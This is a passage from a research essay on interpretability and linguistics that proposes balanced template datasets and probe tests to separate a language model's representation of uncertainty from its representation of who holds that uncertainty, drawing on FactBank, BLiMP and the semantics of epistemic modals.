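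A model's confidence rating depends on more than the words of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question, its own short answer and a request to rate its confidence. When they replaced the activation at the line break straight after the answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The line break comes before the request, so the model had worked out its confidence before it was asked for a rating. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

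Kumaran and colleagues interpret this signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but they only used the model's own answers. If they are right, the signal should be nearly the same when the prompt presents "Lima" as Maria's guess, and it should not change when the prompt adds that Maria is unsure. If it did change, it would have to reflect more than the fit.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report that the probe directions for accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B are almost at right angles, with a *cosine similarity* below 0.04 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained separate correctness probes on 16 sets of questions. They found that most of the directions were close to right angles to each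 other and concluded that models have several kinds of uncertainty.

A right angle between two directions is weaker evidence that they represent different properties than it seems. Llama 3.1 8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Two noisy probes for the same property could also look unrelated. The angle can also depend on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar calculated the two directions from differences between averages, the cosine similarity was +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and −0.63 when the model also had to solve the problem.

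Cohen and colleagues have better evidence in the probes' performance, which usually fell to near chance on other sets of questions. This evidence is limited, because the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right only 58% to 76% of the time even on their own sets. Probes also often worked across different mathematics sets and across different sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, on which Ji and colleagues found their single direction. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ji and colleagues found a common direction for hesitant wording within a single type of question, while Cohen and colleagues found that signs of a coming mistake differ between types such as mathematics, coding and trivia.

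U-Space, the readout by Braun and colleagues, falls between these views. It has separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, and adding one of them to the activations can make a model hesitate over an easy question. But the method forces the four directions to be at right angles, so the angles aren't evidence that the model represents four kinds of uncertainty separately. A better argument for more than one signal comes from combining the reading along these directions with the spread of the output probabilities. For answers of similar length, the combination ranked right and wrong answers correctly 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points more often than the better of the two alone. The gain is small, but it appeared in all three models. As with the other methods, nobody varied who held the uncertainty.

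The evidence favours at least two signals, one that controls how hesitant the model sounds and one or more that predict whether it is right. The evidence for more than two is weaker, because a probe can fail on new questions by overfitting the ones it was trained on. Any number of signals could respond either to everyone's uncertainty or only to the model's own, so counting them doesn't show whose uncertainty they represent.

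Two studies used probes to predict another holder's uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* trained small probes on one model's activations to predict where a much larger model would be more confident, as a way to separate missing knowledge from real randomness. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict how uncertain people had been about general-knowledge questions, measured by the spread of their answers and their response times. They found that the activations matched human uncertainty more closely than the output probabilities did.

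Neither study uses text that states that anyone is unsure. The probes could be succeeding because questions that are hard for one party are often hard for another, and Moore and colleagues found a weak to moderate correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's. A crossed version would use questions on which the two differ, such as one about a date that most models know and few people do, and test whether a probe for human uncertainty still predicts high uncertainty when the model is sure.

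## How are the templates built and the words balanced?

A *template* is a sentence with blanks that a program fills from lists. One template can produce the whole bridge grid: "As to whether [question], [holder] [verb] [expression]." A probe could learn to detect any word in the lists instead of uncertainty, so most of the work is choosing the lists and checking the results. Researchers have already used most of the methods for this in datasets about grammar and negation.

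### From one template to 2,400 sentences

The first list contains the questions. If each has two one-word answers, the same expressions fit all of them. For example, a bridge was built before or after 1900, a door was green or blue, and a meeting was on Monday or Tuesday. The answer named first counts as the proposition. The second list contains the expressions, all four words long:

| Degree | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
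|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | sure it was [answer] | certain it was [answer] | convinced it was [answer] |
| Leaning | inclined to say [answer] | tempted to say [answer] | ready to guess [answer] |
| Undecided | undecided between the two | torn between the two | unsure which it was |

Because either answer can be filled in, the three degrees become five levels, from "sure it was after" to "sure it was before". A rating study then has to confirm that the wordings at each level match.

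The third list contains the holders. Since "you" in a chat is always the user or the model, the simplest four entries are the user as "I", Maria, the user as "you" and the model as "I", with the last two in the assistant's turn. The program then writes every combination:

4 holders × 5 levels × 3 wordings × 40 questions = 2,400 sentences

Each cell gets 120 items. In this version, however, "Maria" appears only in the user's turn and "you" only in the assistant's. Using "I", "you" and "Maria" in both turns removes this link between word and turn and raises the total to 3,600 items.

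The 60 sentences about one bridge are not independent pieces of evidence. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, allows for this in a similar design about clothes. Each prompt states what colours two people wear and then asks about one of them. Crossing the two colours with the person asked about gives eight versions, and 64 pairs of names give 512 test prompts. Shu calculates the margins of error from the 64 groups of eight, not from the 512 prompts. By the same reasoning, the bridge dataset has 40 independent units.

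### Where the wording gives the answer away

| Leak | What a probe could learn | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | "Am", "is" and "are" go with different holders | Add a version with "felt", which is the same for everyone |
| "Certain that", "unsure whether" | "That" and "whether" go with different degrees | Put the question first |
| Length | Some levels or holders need more tokens | Match token counts, or vary length at random in every cell |
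| Name frequency and gender | Some names occur more often at one level | Use every name equally often at every level |
| Presence of a name | Only third-person sentences contain one | Mention all the holders in every text |
| Word order | The same answer or holder always comes first | Use both orders equally often |
| Token that researchers read | The last word differs between cells | Read the end of an identical closing sentence |

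"I felt unsure" and "Maria felt unsure" differ only in the holder. If the name is a single token, they differ in just one token, as a minimal pair must in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). That definition also requires one sentence to be unacceptable, which doesn't apply here. But "I felt sure it was after" hints that the speaker has since changed her mind, so this past-tense version is better as a test set than as the main grid.

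Four words can be more than four tokens, because a model may split a rare word into pieces. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs for English grammar, makes the two sentences in each pair equal in length, but it counts entries in its own word list, where "drop by" is one entry, just like "visit". Shu's test prompts are 15 tokens long in all three models studied. The space before a word can also change how the word splits, so Katz includes it to match ordinary text.

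If "undecided" takes two tokens and "sure" takes one, the final full stop comes one position later in the "undecided" sentence, and a probe could use that position to identify the level. If no suitable single-token words exist, the program can randomly add openings of different lengths to the sentences in every cell, such as "In this town,".

Names also need balancing. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares 200 names that are a single token in three model families with 200 names that take two or three tokens. It matches the pairs on frequency, length, and associated gender and ethnic group. A builder could start with single-token names, half of them women's, as in Belem and colleagues' pool of 32. Since single-token names may be more common in some ethnic groups than others, a second test should use multi-token names.

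Starting every text with "Maria, you and I have talked about the bridge" puts a name in the first- and second-person texts too. But the word for the holder then occurs twice and the other two words once each, so counting words still identifies the holder.

The last leak affected Sridhar and colleagues, who read activations at a letter that differed between the two sentences. A full stop is always the same token, but the word before it can still vary, for example between "before", "after" and "two". Ending every item with the same sentence, such as "The road there is narrow.", puts more distance between that word and the token being read. However, a low score at the later position is ambiguous because the model may not carry the uncertainty that far, so it is safer to read both positions.

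### Two holders in one sentence

The strongest control puts two holders in the same sentence and swaps their states:

| Sentence | Who is unsure? |
|---|---|
| "I am certain and Maria is unsure." | Maria |
| "I am unsure and Maria is certain." | The speaker |

A *bag-of-words* classifier uses only the number of times each word occurs. These two sentences contain the same words, so the classifier must give the same answer to both and will be right about one of them. More data can't raise its accuracy above 50%. Putting one sentence in the training set and the other in the test set can push accuracy below 50%, because the classifier learns the wrong label for the test sentence. Both sentences should therefore go in the same set.

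*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) used bag-of-words scores to check its generated sentences. One task was to decide whether a given noun, such as "professor", does the action in a sentence such as "the student was helped by the professor". Another was to decide whether a "not" applies to a given verb. A bag-of-words model scored 51.3% and 50.9% on these tasks, so word choice provided almost no information about the answers. On a test of word order it scored 55%, compared with 70% in an earlier study by other researchers with less controlled data.

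A classifier that sees only pairs of neighbouring words can still solve the bridge sentences, because "am unsure" occurs only when the speaker is unsure. If "felt" replaces "am" and "is", the classifier needs three words, "I felt unsure". Ettinger and colleagues had the same problem with "not" and put adverbs between it and the verb, as in "not actually helping". The equivalent here is to put a phrase after each subject, as in "I, after reading the plaque twice, felt unsure and Maria, after reading the plaque twice, felt certain." The classifier then needs a window of eight words to connect "I" with "unsure".

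Extra words don't stop a model from linking each holder to the next word for a state. Three of the four sequence models that Ettinger and colleagues tested scored between 96.6% and 99% on the negation task. The researchers suspect that these models simply linked "not" to the next verb. Pronouns make that strategy fail:

| Text | Is the person who asked unsure? |
|---|---|
| "Maria asked Tom about the bridge. She felt unsure and he felt certain." | Yes |
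| "Tom asked Maria about the bridge. She felt unsure and he felt certain." | No |
| "Maria asked Tom about the bridge. She felt certain and he felt unsure." | No |
| "Tom asked Maria about the bridge. She felt certain and he felt unsure." | Yes |

All four texts contain the same words. The answer is an XOR of the order of the names and the order of the states, like the XOR of pronoun and turn in a chat. A linear classifier on windows of up to six words has no feature that contains both orders, so it can get at most three of the four right. Matching the first name to the first state gets only two right. A linear probe can get all four right only if the model has combined information from both sentences.

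The label has to be about the speaker, since "she felt unsure" would be enough to show that Maria is unsure. For the speaker, a description can replace the pronoun "I": "I reached the bridge before Maria did. The first to arrive felt unsure and the second felt certain." The matching text begins "Maria reached the bridge before I did" instead. Small models may not work out who is meant, so these texts are better for testing than for training.

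### Choosing and splitting the propositions

The main grid should use propositions that the model can't check, and the builder can test for this. Belem and colleagues asked four models whether each of 110 such statements was true, false or unknown. GPT-4 answered "unknown" every time and ChatGPT 90% of the time. A model may still lean toward one answer, for instance by assuming that most bridges are modern, so it helps to record the probability it gives each answer before adding any holder.

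A second set can use facts that the model knows. If the question is whether the Brooklyn Bridge opened before or after 1900, "Maria is sure it was before" reports a true belief and "Maria is sure it was after" a false one. Forty such questions give another 2,400 sentences. If the right answer comes first in half the questions, truth varies independently of the holder and the degree. Nguyen and Salim, and separately Belem and colleagues, found that the truth of a claim affects models' answers about who believes it. This set would test whether truth also affects a probe.

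The program then divides the sentences by proposition and by wording. With 30 questions and two wordings for training, the main grid splits like this:

| | Wordings 1 and 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions | 1,200 sentences, for training | 600 |
| 10 other questions | 400 | 200 |

The 200 sentences in the last cell are the hardest test because both the question and the wording are new. If a probe fails there, the other two test cells show which change caused the failure. Repeating the test with a different wording held out shows whether one odd phrase is responsible.

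A split tests generalisation only to the kinds of items it holds out. Shu used one set of names to calculate a direction in the activations meant to represent how the two people's colours combine. In prompts with new names, it captured between 80% and 89% of the corresponding variation. The colours and templates were the same in both sets, so this is evidence that the direction works for new names, but it doesn't show whether the direction works for new wording. Ettinger and colleagues also held out some of the adverbs between "not" and the verb, so their classifier couldn't rely on sequences it had memorised.

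Any preprocessing also has to be fitted on the training data alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 784 prompts, and each activation has 2,048 numbers, so a probe could fit noise. The paper therefore reduces each activation to 16 numbers, using a formula calculated from only the training data.

### Running a classifier on the text alone

Holding out a wording does not guarantee a hard test. Suppose a classifier that counts words trains on wordings 1 and 2. It can learn that "it" goes with being sure, an extra "to" with leaning and "between" with being undecided. In wording 3, "convinced it was before" contains "it" and "ready to guess before" contains the extra "to", so the classifier gets the degree right at four of the five levels without having learned "convinced" or "guess". It gets only "unsure which it was" wrong, because that phrase also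 contains "it".

Running text-only classifiers on the same split as the probe exposes such cues. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares four, which use single words, single words plus neighbouring pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone. Words that occur in most texts count for less, a weighting known as *TF-IDF*. The best of the four becomes the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also includes the score from always giving the most common answer, and reports how far the probe exceeds the strongest baseline. In the bridge grid, always answering "not sure" would be right 60% of the time, because three of the five levels are "not sure".

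These baselines can score nearly as high as probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophantic answers with a TF-IDF classifier, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 3 12B, the classifier scored 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes. Most of what those probes detected may therefore have been visible in the wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

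A fair comparison gives both classifiers the same amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text classifier's score rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with all of them. The comparison should also cover every test set, because two classifiers that tie on the original data may have learned different things. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a text classifier trained on artificial examples did much worse on other datasets than a probe did.

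On single-holder sentences with familiar wording, a text classifier should score close to 100%, since the words identify the degree and the holder. No probe can do much better, so a probe's perfect score on these sentences is not evidence that it uses more than the words. The two-holder sentences are a better test, provided that the baselines include longer windows. In BLiMP, a model that predicts each word from the previous four gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 61.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

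### Checking with readers

Balanced sentences can still be ungrammatical or ambiguous. For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each of 67 sets, or 6,700 judgments. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time. For a set to pass, the majority had to agree with the intended answer on at least four of its five pairs. Two sets beyond the 67 failed.

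The bridge template has 60 combinations of holder, level and wording. Testing each with five questions and 20 readers would take 6,000 judgments. Readers should say who is unsure, how unsure that person is and how natural the sentence sounds. If a wording fails for "you", it has to be removed for every holder, because otherwise its presence would be a clue to the holder. Careless readers have to be excluded too. Belem and colleagues removed 5 of their 99 participants because their ratings hardly followed the group's agreed order of the expressions.

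### Templates or text written by a model

Language models can write more varied sentences than templates produce. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model wrote 50 responses to each question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusing to answer. People then rated the responses. The prompt asked for all 50 to convey the same answer, which a refusal can't do, so a probe could recognise the lowest level from the missing answer. That matters little for a study of how people rate confidence, but the sentences in a minimal pair should differ only in the factor being tested.

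A model might also use different words for different holders, as *New York Times* writers did with "sure" and "chance". Correcting this afterwards would mean rewriting most of the sentences.

It is easier to collect expressions freely and put them into fixed templates. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), ten crowdworkers per language each supplied five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty. Du and colleagues' 19 ways of wording a claim could vary the tone, such as with formal and informal versions, but some would change more than the style. Hearsay adds another holder, and sarcasm can reverse the meaning.

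Text written by a model is still useful for testing. If a probe trained on templates also works on freely written sentences, it is unlikely to depend on the templates' filler words.

### Are the sentences too unnatural?

People rarely say "As to whether the bridge was built before or after 1900, you are torn between the two." A model may process such a sentence differently from ordinary text, so a result could be caused by the odd wording rather than the uncertainty.

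The same objection applies to BLiMP, whose program sometimes produces sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so implausibility can't explain a difference between them. That is a good answer for pairs that differ only in degree, such as "you are torn" and "you are certain", if readers find them equally odd. It doesn't work for "I am torn" and "you are torn", because changing the holder makes the second sentence odder.

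To help with this, the researcher takes the difference between "you are torn" and "you are certain", then subtracts the same difference for "I". The oddness of "you are" cancels out if it affects both levels equally. Researchers can test that assumption with readers' ratings of naturalness or with the model's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to a word or sentence. Katz uses surprisal for rating scales.

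Templates also leave out some of the most natural ways to express uncertainty, because every expression in the grid has to work for every holder. "Search me" means that the speaker has no idea, but "Search Maria" doesn't mean that Maria has no idea. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) makes the more general point that many constructions have no close minimal pair.

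Ettinger and colleagues limited how unnatural their sentences were by using common words and at most one relative clause in each. A dataset builder can do the same and then test the probe on ordinary text, such as FactBank's news reports. Those reports are too unbalanced to show what a probe has learned, but they can show whether it works outside the templates.

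## What changes when one person's uncertainty is reported inside another's?

In "I am certain and Maria is unsure", both holders' attitudes concern the same question, such as whether a bridge was built before 1900. "Tom is sure that Maria is unsure whether the bridge was built before 1900" also has two holders, but Tom is sure about Maria's state of mind. He may know the exact date or have no idea. A probe that classifies this sentence as expressing certainty about the bridge has linked Tom's certainty to the wrong proposition.

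### Counting the layers

*Embedding depth* is the number of reported mental states or speech acts that enclose the proposition:

| Depth | Sentence | What each holder's state is about | What the speaker vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "The bridge was built before 1900." | No reported holder | The bridge's age |
| 1 | "Maria is unsure whether the bridge was built before 1900." | Maria: the bridge | Maria's state |
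| 2 | "Tom is sure that Maria is unsure whether ..." | Tom: Maria's state; Maria: the bridge | Tom's state |
| 3 | "Anna is sure that Tom is sure that Maria is unsure whether ..." | Anna: Tom's state; Tom: Maria's state; Maria: the bridge | Anna's state |

When a speaker reports someone else's account of a third person's uncertainty, the speaker commits only to the outermost layer. In a depth-2 sentence such as "Tom says Maria is unsure of the date", Tom may be wrong and Maria may know the date, so the correct label is "unsure, according to Tom". FactBank stores chains of sources for this reason.

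The outer verb can change what the speaker is committed to. "Tom is aware that Maria is unsure" commits the speaker to Maria's uncertainty as well as Tom's awareness of it. "Tom is unsure whether Maria is certain" doesn't establish how uncertain Maria is, so a dataset can label that sentence for Tom's uncertainty but not for hers.

Two layers of uncertainty also produce two entropies. Suppose Tom thinks there is an 80% chance that Maria is undecided (1 bit) and a 20% chance that she is sure (0.14 bits). His own uncertainty about her state is 0.72 bits, and his best estimate of her uncertainty about the bridge is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.83 bits. These values are too close to tell which one a probe's output follows. If Tom is 98% sure that Maria is undecided, they become 0.14 and 0.98 bits, which are easy to tell apart.

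### Whose information does "might" depend on?

"Might" and "probably" express uncertainty without naming a holder. In "The bridge might predate 1900", the holder is usually the speaker. The depth is still 0, because the sentence expresses the speaker's uncertainty without reporting it. Adding "Maria thinks" at the front makes Maria the holder, but the position of "might" matters:

- "Maria thinks the bridge might predate 1900." (Maria is unsure about the bridge.)
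- "Maria might think the bridge predates 1900." (The speaker is unsure about Maria.)

Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, argues that "it might be raining" is not short for "for all I know, it is raining". "It is raining and it might not be raining" and "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining" both sound contradictory. But people can easily suppose that it is raining and they don't know it, whereas "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" makes no sense. If "might" described the speaker's knowledge, both would be easy to suppose.

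Yalcin instead evaluates a sentence against a possible world, w, and a body of information, s. He treats the information as the set of worlds it leaves open. With M for the set of worlds that Maria's beliefs leave open, the rules are:

"might p" is true at (s, w) if p is true in at least one world in s

"Maria thinks q" is true at (s, w) if q is true at (M, w′) for every world w′ in M

"Thinks" replaces the body of information s with Maria's information M, so a "might" after "thinks" depends on M. If Maria believes the bridge dates from either 1895 or 1910, "Maria thinks the bridge might predate 1900" is true, even if the speaker knows the date is 1910. Yalcin extends the approach to "probably" by adding probabilities to the body of information.

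On this account, "Maria thinks it might" has one layer. The older approach gives it two, because it requires Maria to have a belief about what her own beliefs leave open. Yalcin's counterexample is a guard dog that goes to investigate a noise. "Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs" can be true even if Fido has no beliefs about his beliefs, which is a good reason to label such sentences depth 1.

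Stephenson (2007), in *A Parallel Account of Epistemic Modals and Predicates of Personal Taste*, identifies the same holder by a different argument. She evaluates sentences relative to a "judge", whose knowledge determines what might be the case, and "think" always makes its subject the judge. Words for taste are more flexible, so someone whose cat is enjoying its dinner can say "I think it's tasty" and mean tasty to the cat. But someone who knows what is in his dog's bowl can't say "I think it might be table scraps" to mean that the dog can't rule it out. A dataset can therefore use "I think it might" for the speaker's own uncertainty, even when the text mentions other people.

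Stephenson's rule initially gives two layers, since Sue has to believe that her own knowledge leaves rain open. Stephenson reduces these to one by assuming that believing something is the same as believing that one knows it. She and Yalcin therefore agree that Sue holds the uncertainty, but Stephenson's count of the layers depends on that assumption.

*On the event relativity of modal auxiliaries* (Hacquard 2010) ties the modal to an event, which supplies a time and participants. For a bare "might", the event is the act of speaking. Inside a report, it is the nearest act of thinking or saying, so in "Tom thinks that Maria thinks it might predate 1900" the uncertainty is Maria's. The linguist Craige Roberts disagrees that grammatical position determines whose uncertainty it is, and ties the modal to a person whose information is under discussion.

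### When "might" has no clear holder

Bare modals cause more disagreement than embedded ones. In one of Stephenson's dialogues, Sam says that Bill might be in his office and Sue replies, "No, he can't be. He never works on Fridays." If Sam had described only his own knowledge, Sue would have no reason to contradict him. Stephenson argues that a speaker needs only his own information to propose a "might" claim, but once the others accept it, it holds for the whole group.

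Another response is that context often doesn't pick out one person or group. In *CIA Leaks*, von Fintel and Gillies criticise theories on which the truth of a "might" sentence depends on who is assessing it. In *'Might' Made Right* (2011), they argue that this indeterminacy in context can explain the puzzling cases. *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals* (Dowell 2011) discusses an example of theirs in which Alex is helping her roommate Billy look for her keys and says, "You might have left them in the car." The challenge is that no single body of information seems to fit all our intuitions about the exchange. If von Fintel and Gillies are right, some bare modals have no single correct label for annotators to find.

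A bare "might" can even express uncertainty that the speaker doesn't share. *Epistemic Modals in Context* (Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson, 2005) gives an example in which Ann is secretly preparing a party for Bill and hides when she sees a bus he often takes. Bill is watching her from elsewhere. When a friend asks him why she is hiding, he says, "I might be on that bus." He knows he isn't, so the uncertainty is Ann's. Stephenson suggests that his answer is short for "Ann is hiding because I might be on that bus", and that "because" can make Ann the judge. Some English speakers don't accept the sentence with this meaning.

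"Maria said it might rain" is also hard to label. It may report only Maria's information, but in "Maria said it might rain, so take an umbrella", the speaker seems to share her uncertainty and mentions her mainly as a source. Putting her words in quotation marks shows that "might" was her word, but the speaker may still agree with her.

Other verbs don't combine well with these modals. Anand and Hacquard (2013), in *Epistemics and attitudes*, asked 63 speakers of French, Italian and Spanish to rate sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 7. These modals averaged 6.2 after verbs such as "think" and "say", 5.8 after verbs such as "realise", and 2.7 after verbs such as "want" and "demand". After "hope" and "fear", the equivalent of "might" averaged 5.0 and that of "must" only 2.6. After "doubt", they averaged 6.1 and 3.1. The results may not carry over exactly to English, but they suggest that not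 every verb that takes a "that" clause will work in a template.

The main grid can avoid all this by using "certain" and "unsure" with a stated holder. A separate test set can include modals, with these restrictions:

| Sentence | Whose uncertainty? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "I think the bridge might predate 1900." | The speaker's | Include |
| "Maria thinks the bridge might predate 1900." | Maria's | Include |
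| "Tom is sure that Maria thinks the bridge might predate 1900." | Maria's, according to Tom | Include at depth 2 |
| "The bridge might predate 1900.", on its own | Usually the speaker's | Ask readers |
| The same sentence as a reply in a conversation | The speaker's, the group's or another person's | Exclude |
| "Maria said the bridge might predate 1900." | Maria's, and perhaps the speaker's | Ask readers |
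| "Maria wants it to be the case that the bridge might predate 1900." | Unclear | Exclude |

Readers can answer "Who can't rule out that the bridge predates 1900?" by choosing the speaker, Maria, both or "can't tell". The dataset should keep the share of readers who gave each answer, because a majority label would hide the difference between a sentence on which everyone agrees and one that splits readers 55 to 45.

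"Might" also leaves the degree of uncertainty open. By Yalcin's rule, "Maria thinks it might" is true if it happens in at least one world she hasn't ruled out, so her credence could be 0.05 or 0.95. These sentences are therefore better for testing who is unsure than how unsure they are.

### Deeper sentences are longer and name more people

The sentences at depths 0 to 3 have 6, 10, 14 and 18 words. Each layer adds four words, including a name and a word for a state of mind, and moves the outermost holder further from the mention of the bridge. A probe can therefore identify the depth from the number of names. If a probe for Maria's uncertainty does worse at depth 2, the cause could be the nesting, the greater length or the presence of Tom's name.

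Fillers of the same length can separate these causes. Each opening below has four words and comes before "Maria is unsure whether the bridge was built before 1900":

| Opening | Depth | What it adds to Maria's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom is sure that ..." | 2 | A name, a state of mind and a layer |
| "Tom is aware that ..." | 2 | The same, but the speaker still vouches for Maria's uncertainty |
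| "Tom is sure and ..." | 1 | A name and a state of mind, but no layer |
| "Tom is late because ..." | 1 | A name and a subordinate clause, but no state of mind |
| "Tom is tall and ..." | 1 | A name and four words |

The first and third openings differ only in "that" and "and", but Tom is sure about Maria in the version with "that" and about the bridge in the version with "and". The version with "and" is slightly awkward because "sure" doesn't go well with the later "whether", so readers should confirm that they understand it this way.

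The second opening is necessary because most nesting also weakens the speaker's commitment. With "Tom is sure that", the speaker no longer vouches for Maria's uncertainty. If a probe's output falls with "Tom is sure that" but not with "Tom is aware that", the lost commitment probably explains the fall. If it falls with both and stays the same with the three fillers, nesting is the better explanation.

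Two fillers can bring a depth-0 sentence to 14 words, as in "Tom is tall and Maria is small and the bridge was built before 1900". The program should still compare token counts.

Matching word order and distance matters even when a question seems to depend on grammar. Rudinger and colleagues compared a network that read a sentence word by word with one that followed its grammatical tree. The word-by-word network was reliably better at predicting whether an event had happened according to the author. A model's success on nested sentences is therefore not evidence that it has built a nested structure.

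### Keeping the innermost holder from always coming last

In every sentence so far with a holder, the person who is unsure about the bridge is also the last person named. A probe could learn that rule and identify the innermost holder correctly at any depth. English lets the outer report come second, which breaks the link:

| Sentence | Unsure about the bridge | Last person named |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom believes Maria is unsure of the bridge's age." | Maria | Maria |
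| "Maria is unsure of the bridge's age, Tom believes." | Maria | Tom |
| "Maria believes Tom is unsure of the bridge's age." | Tom | Tom |
| "Tom is unsure of the bridge's age, Maria believes." | Tom | Maria |

All four sentences contain the same words, and always choosing the first name, or always the last, gives the right answer half the time. Choosing the name next to "is unsure" still works every time. Pronouns remove that cue, as in "Maria met Tom at the bridge. He believes she is unsure of its age." Swapping the names in the first sentence of this example changes which name comes last but not who is unsure.

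Moving "Tom believes" to the end may make it sound like an aside and make the speaker seem more willing to vouch for Maria's uncertainty. Readers can rate how likely it is that Maria really is unsure. If the ratings differ between the two orders, a third option is to name someone in the proposition, as in "Tom believes Maria is unsure whether Anna designed the bridge", where Anna comes last but the sentence doesn't report her state of mind.

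Crossing depth with degree and holder requires each holder to appear in each layer. The speaker, the addressee, Maria and Tom form 12 ordered pairs if nobody reports on their own state. With two inner degrees ("certain" and "unsure"), two outer ones ("believes" and "suspects") and both orders, one proposition needs 96 sentences. At depth 3, 24 ordered triples and eight combinations of degrees give 192 sentences even in a single order. A smaller sample at depth 3 is enough for a test set, as long as every holder appears equally often in each layer.

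Nesting also makes it easier to write natural sentences about the addressee, such as "Tom believes you are unsure of the bridge's age."

### How well do language models identify nested holders?

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested seven language models on FactBank without training them for the task. The test set has 280 sentences and 1,326 correct answers, each consisting of a source, an event and a label.

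They tried two designs. In the first, one prompt asks the model to find the events, identify the sources and assign the labels. In the second, a smaller model trained on FactBank finds the events and the language model does the rest. The scores below are for the second design. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds:

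| Model | Author's view | Nested sources' views |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.9% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.6% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 75.2% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.3% | 18.2% |

o1 ranked first for the author's view but only fifth for nested sources. Providing the events raised scores for the author's view by an average of 5.9 points over the first design, but scores for nested sources by only 2.0.

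An answer counts only if the source, the event and the label are all correct, so we can't conclude from the scores that the models misjudge a nested source's certainty three times out of four. Murzaku and Rambow sorted 326 errors that R1 made on nested sources. The source was wrong in 123 of them, and an event was missing from the answer in another 77. The remaining 126 were invented events and wrong labels, but the paper's text and table disagree about which group had 73 errors and which had 53. At most 22% of the errors were therefore wrong labels for a correctly identified source and event.

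Some of the source errors also reflect FactBank's conventions. FactBank records a source as a single word, such as "Inc." for a company, and in 13 cases the expected answer was "it". Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert the models' answers to the right format, which raised R1's nested score from 17.5% to 25.3%. Giving GPT-4o the correct sources as a guide raised the score only to 27.1%, so formatting doesn't explain most of the gap.

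These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each result comes from a single run. The prompt also gives "might" and "likely" the same label, although a study of uncertainty needs to keep those degrees apart. A template dataset would be easier to interpret because each sentence names its holders and has one known proposition, so a wrong answer would have to be a mistake about who is unsure or how unsure that person is.

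KaBLE includes three types of question about nested knowledge, based on sentences such as "James knows that Mary knows that p". Suzgun and colleagues report that some models did well at confirming the stated knowledge but were significantly less accurate on the other two types. Both uses of "knows" imply that p is true, so a model can sometimes answer correctly by checking p and ignoring James and Mary. When p is false, the sentence can't be true, and the researchers don't always assume that there is a right answer.

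Replacing "knows" with "is sure" and "is unsure" would avoid both problems. A researcher could give a model the sentence "Tom is sure that Maria is unsure whether the bridge was built before 1900", then ask whether Maria is unsure according to Tom, and whether Tom himself is unsure about the bridge's age. The correct answers are "yes" and "the text doesn't say". A model that answers "no" to the second question has mistaken Tom's certainty about Maria for certainty about the bridge.

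## Which generalization tests separate an uncertainty representation from a holder representation?

A model can answer correctly that Maria is unsure without having a general representation of uncertainty. Its activations might represent the speaker's uncertainty in one way and Maria's in an unrelated way. A probe trained and tested on a single holder can't distinguish this from a single representation used for all holders. The tests below therefore train a probe on some cells of the grid and test it on others. A little algebra shows what each test can detect.

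### Four parts of an activation

For the four sentences in the first bridge grid, let u be +1 for "unsure" and −1 for "certain", and let s be +1 for the speaker and −1 for Maria. The average activation in each cell is

h = m + u·a + s·b + u·s·c

The vector m is the average of all four cells. The effect of the degree is a, which is half the difference between the average of the "unsure" cells and the average of the "certain" cells, and b is the corresponding effect of the holder. The *interaction*, c, is the part that depends on the combination of degree and holder. Any four averages fit this formula exactly, so it assumes nothing about the model. With the five-level scale, "unsure" becomes the "undecided" level and "certain" becomes the average of the two "sure" levels, which cancels the leaning.

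The uncertainty direction for one holder is half the difference between that holder's two cells. The terms m and s·b cancel, which leaves

a + s·c

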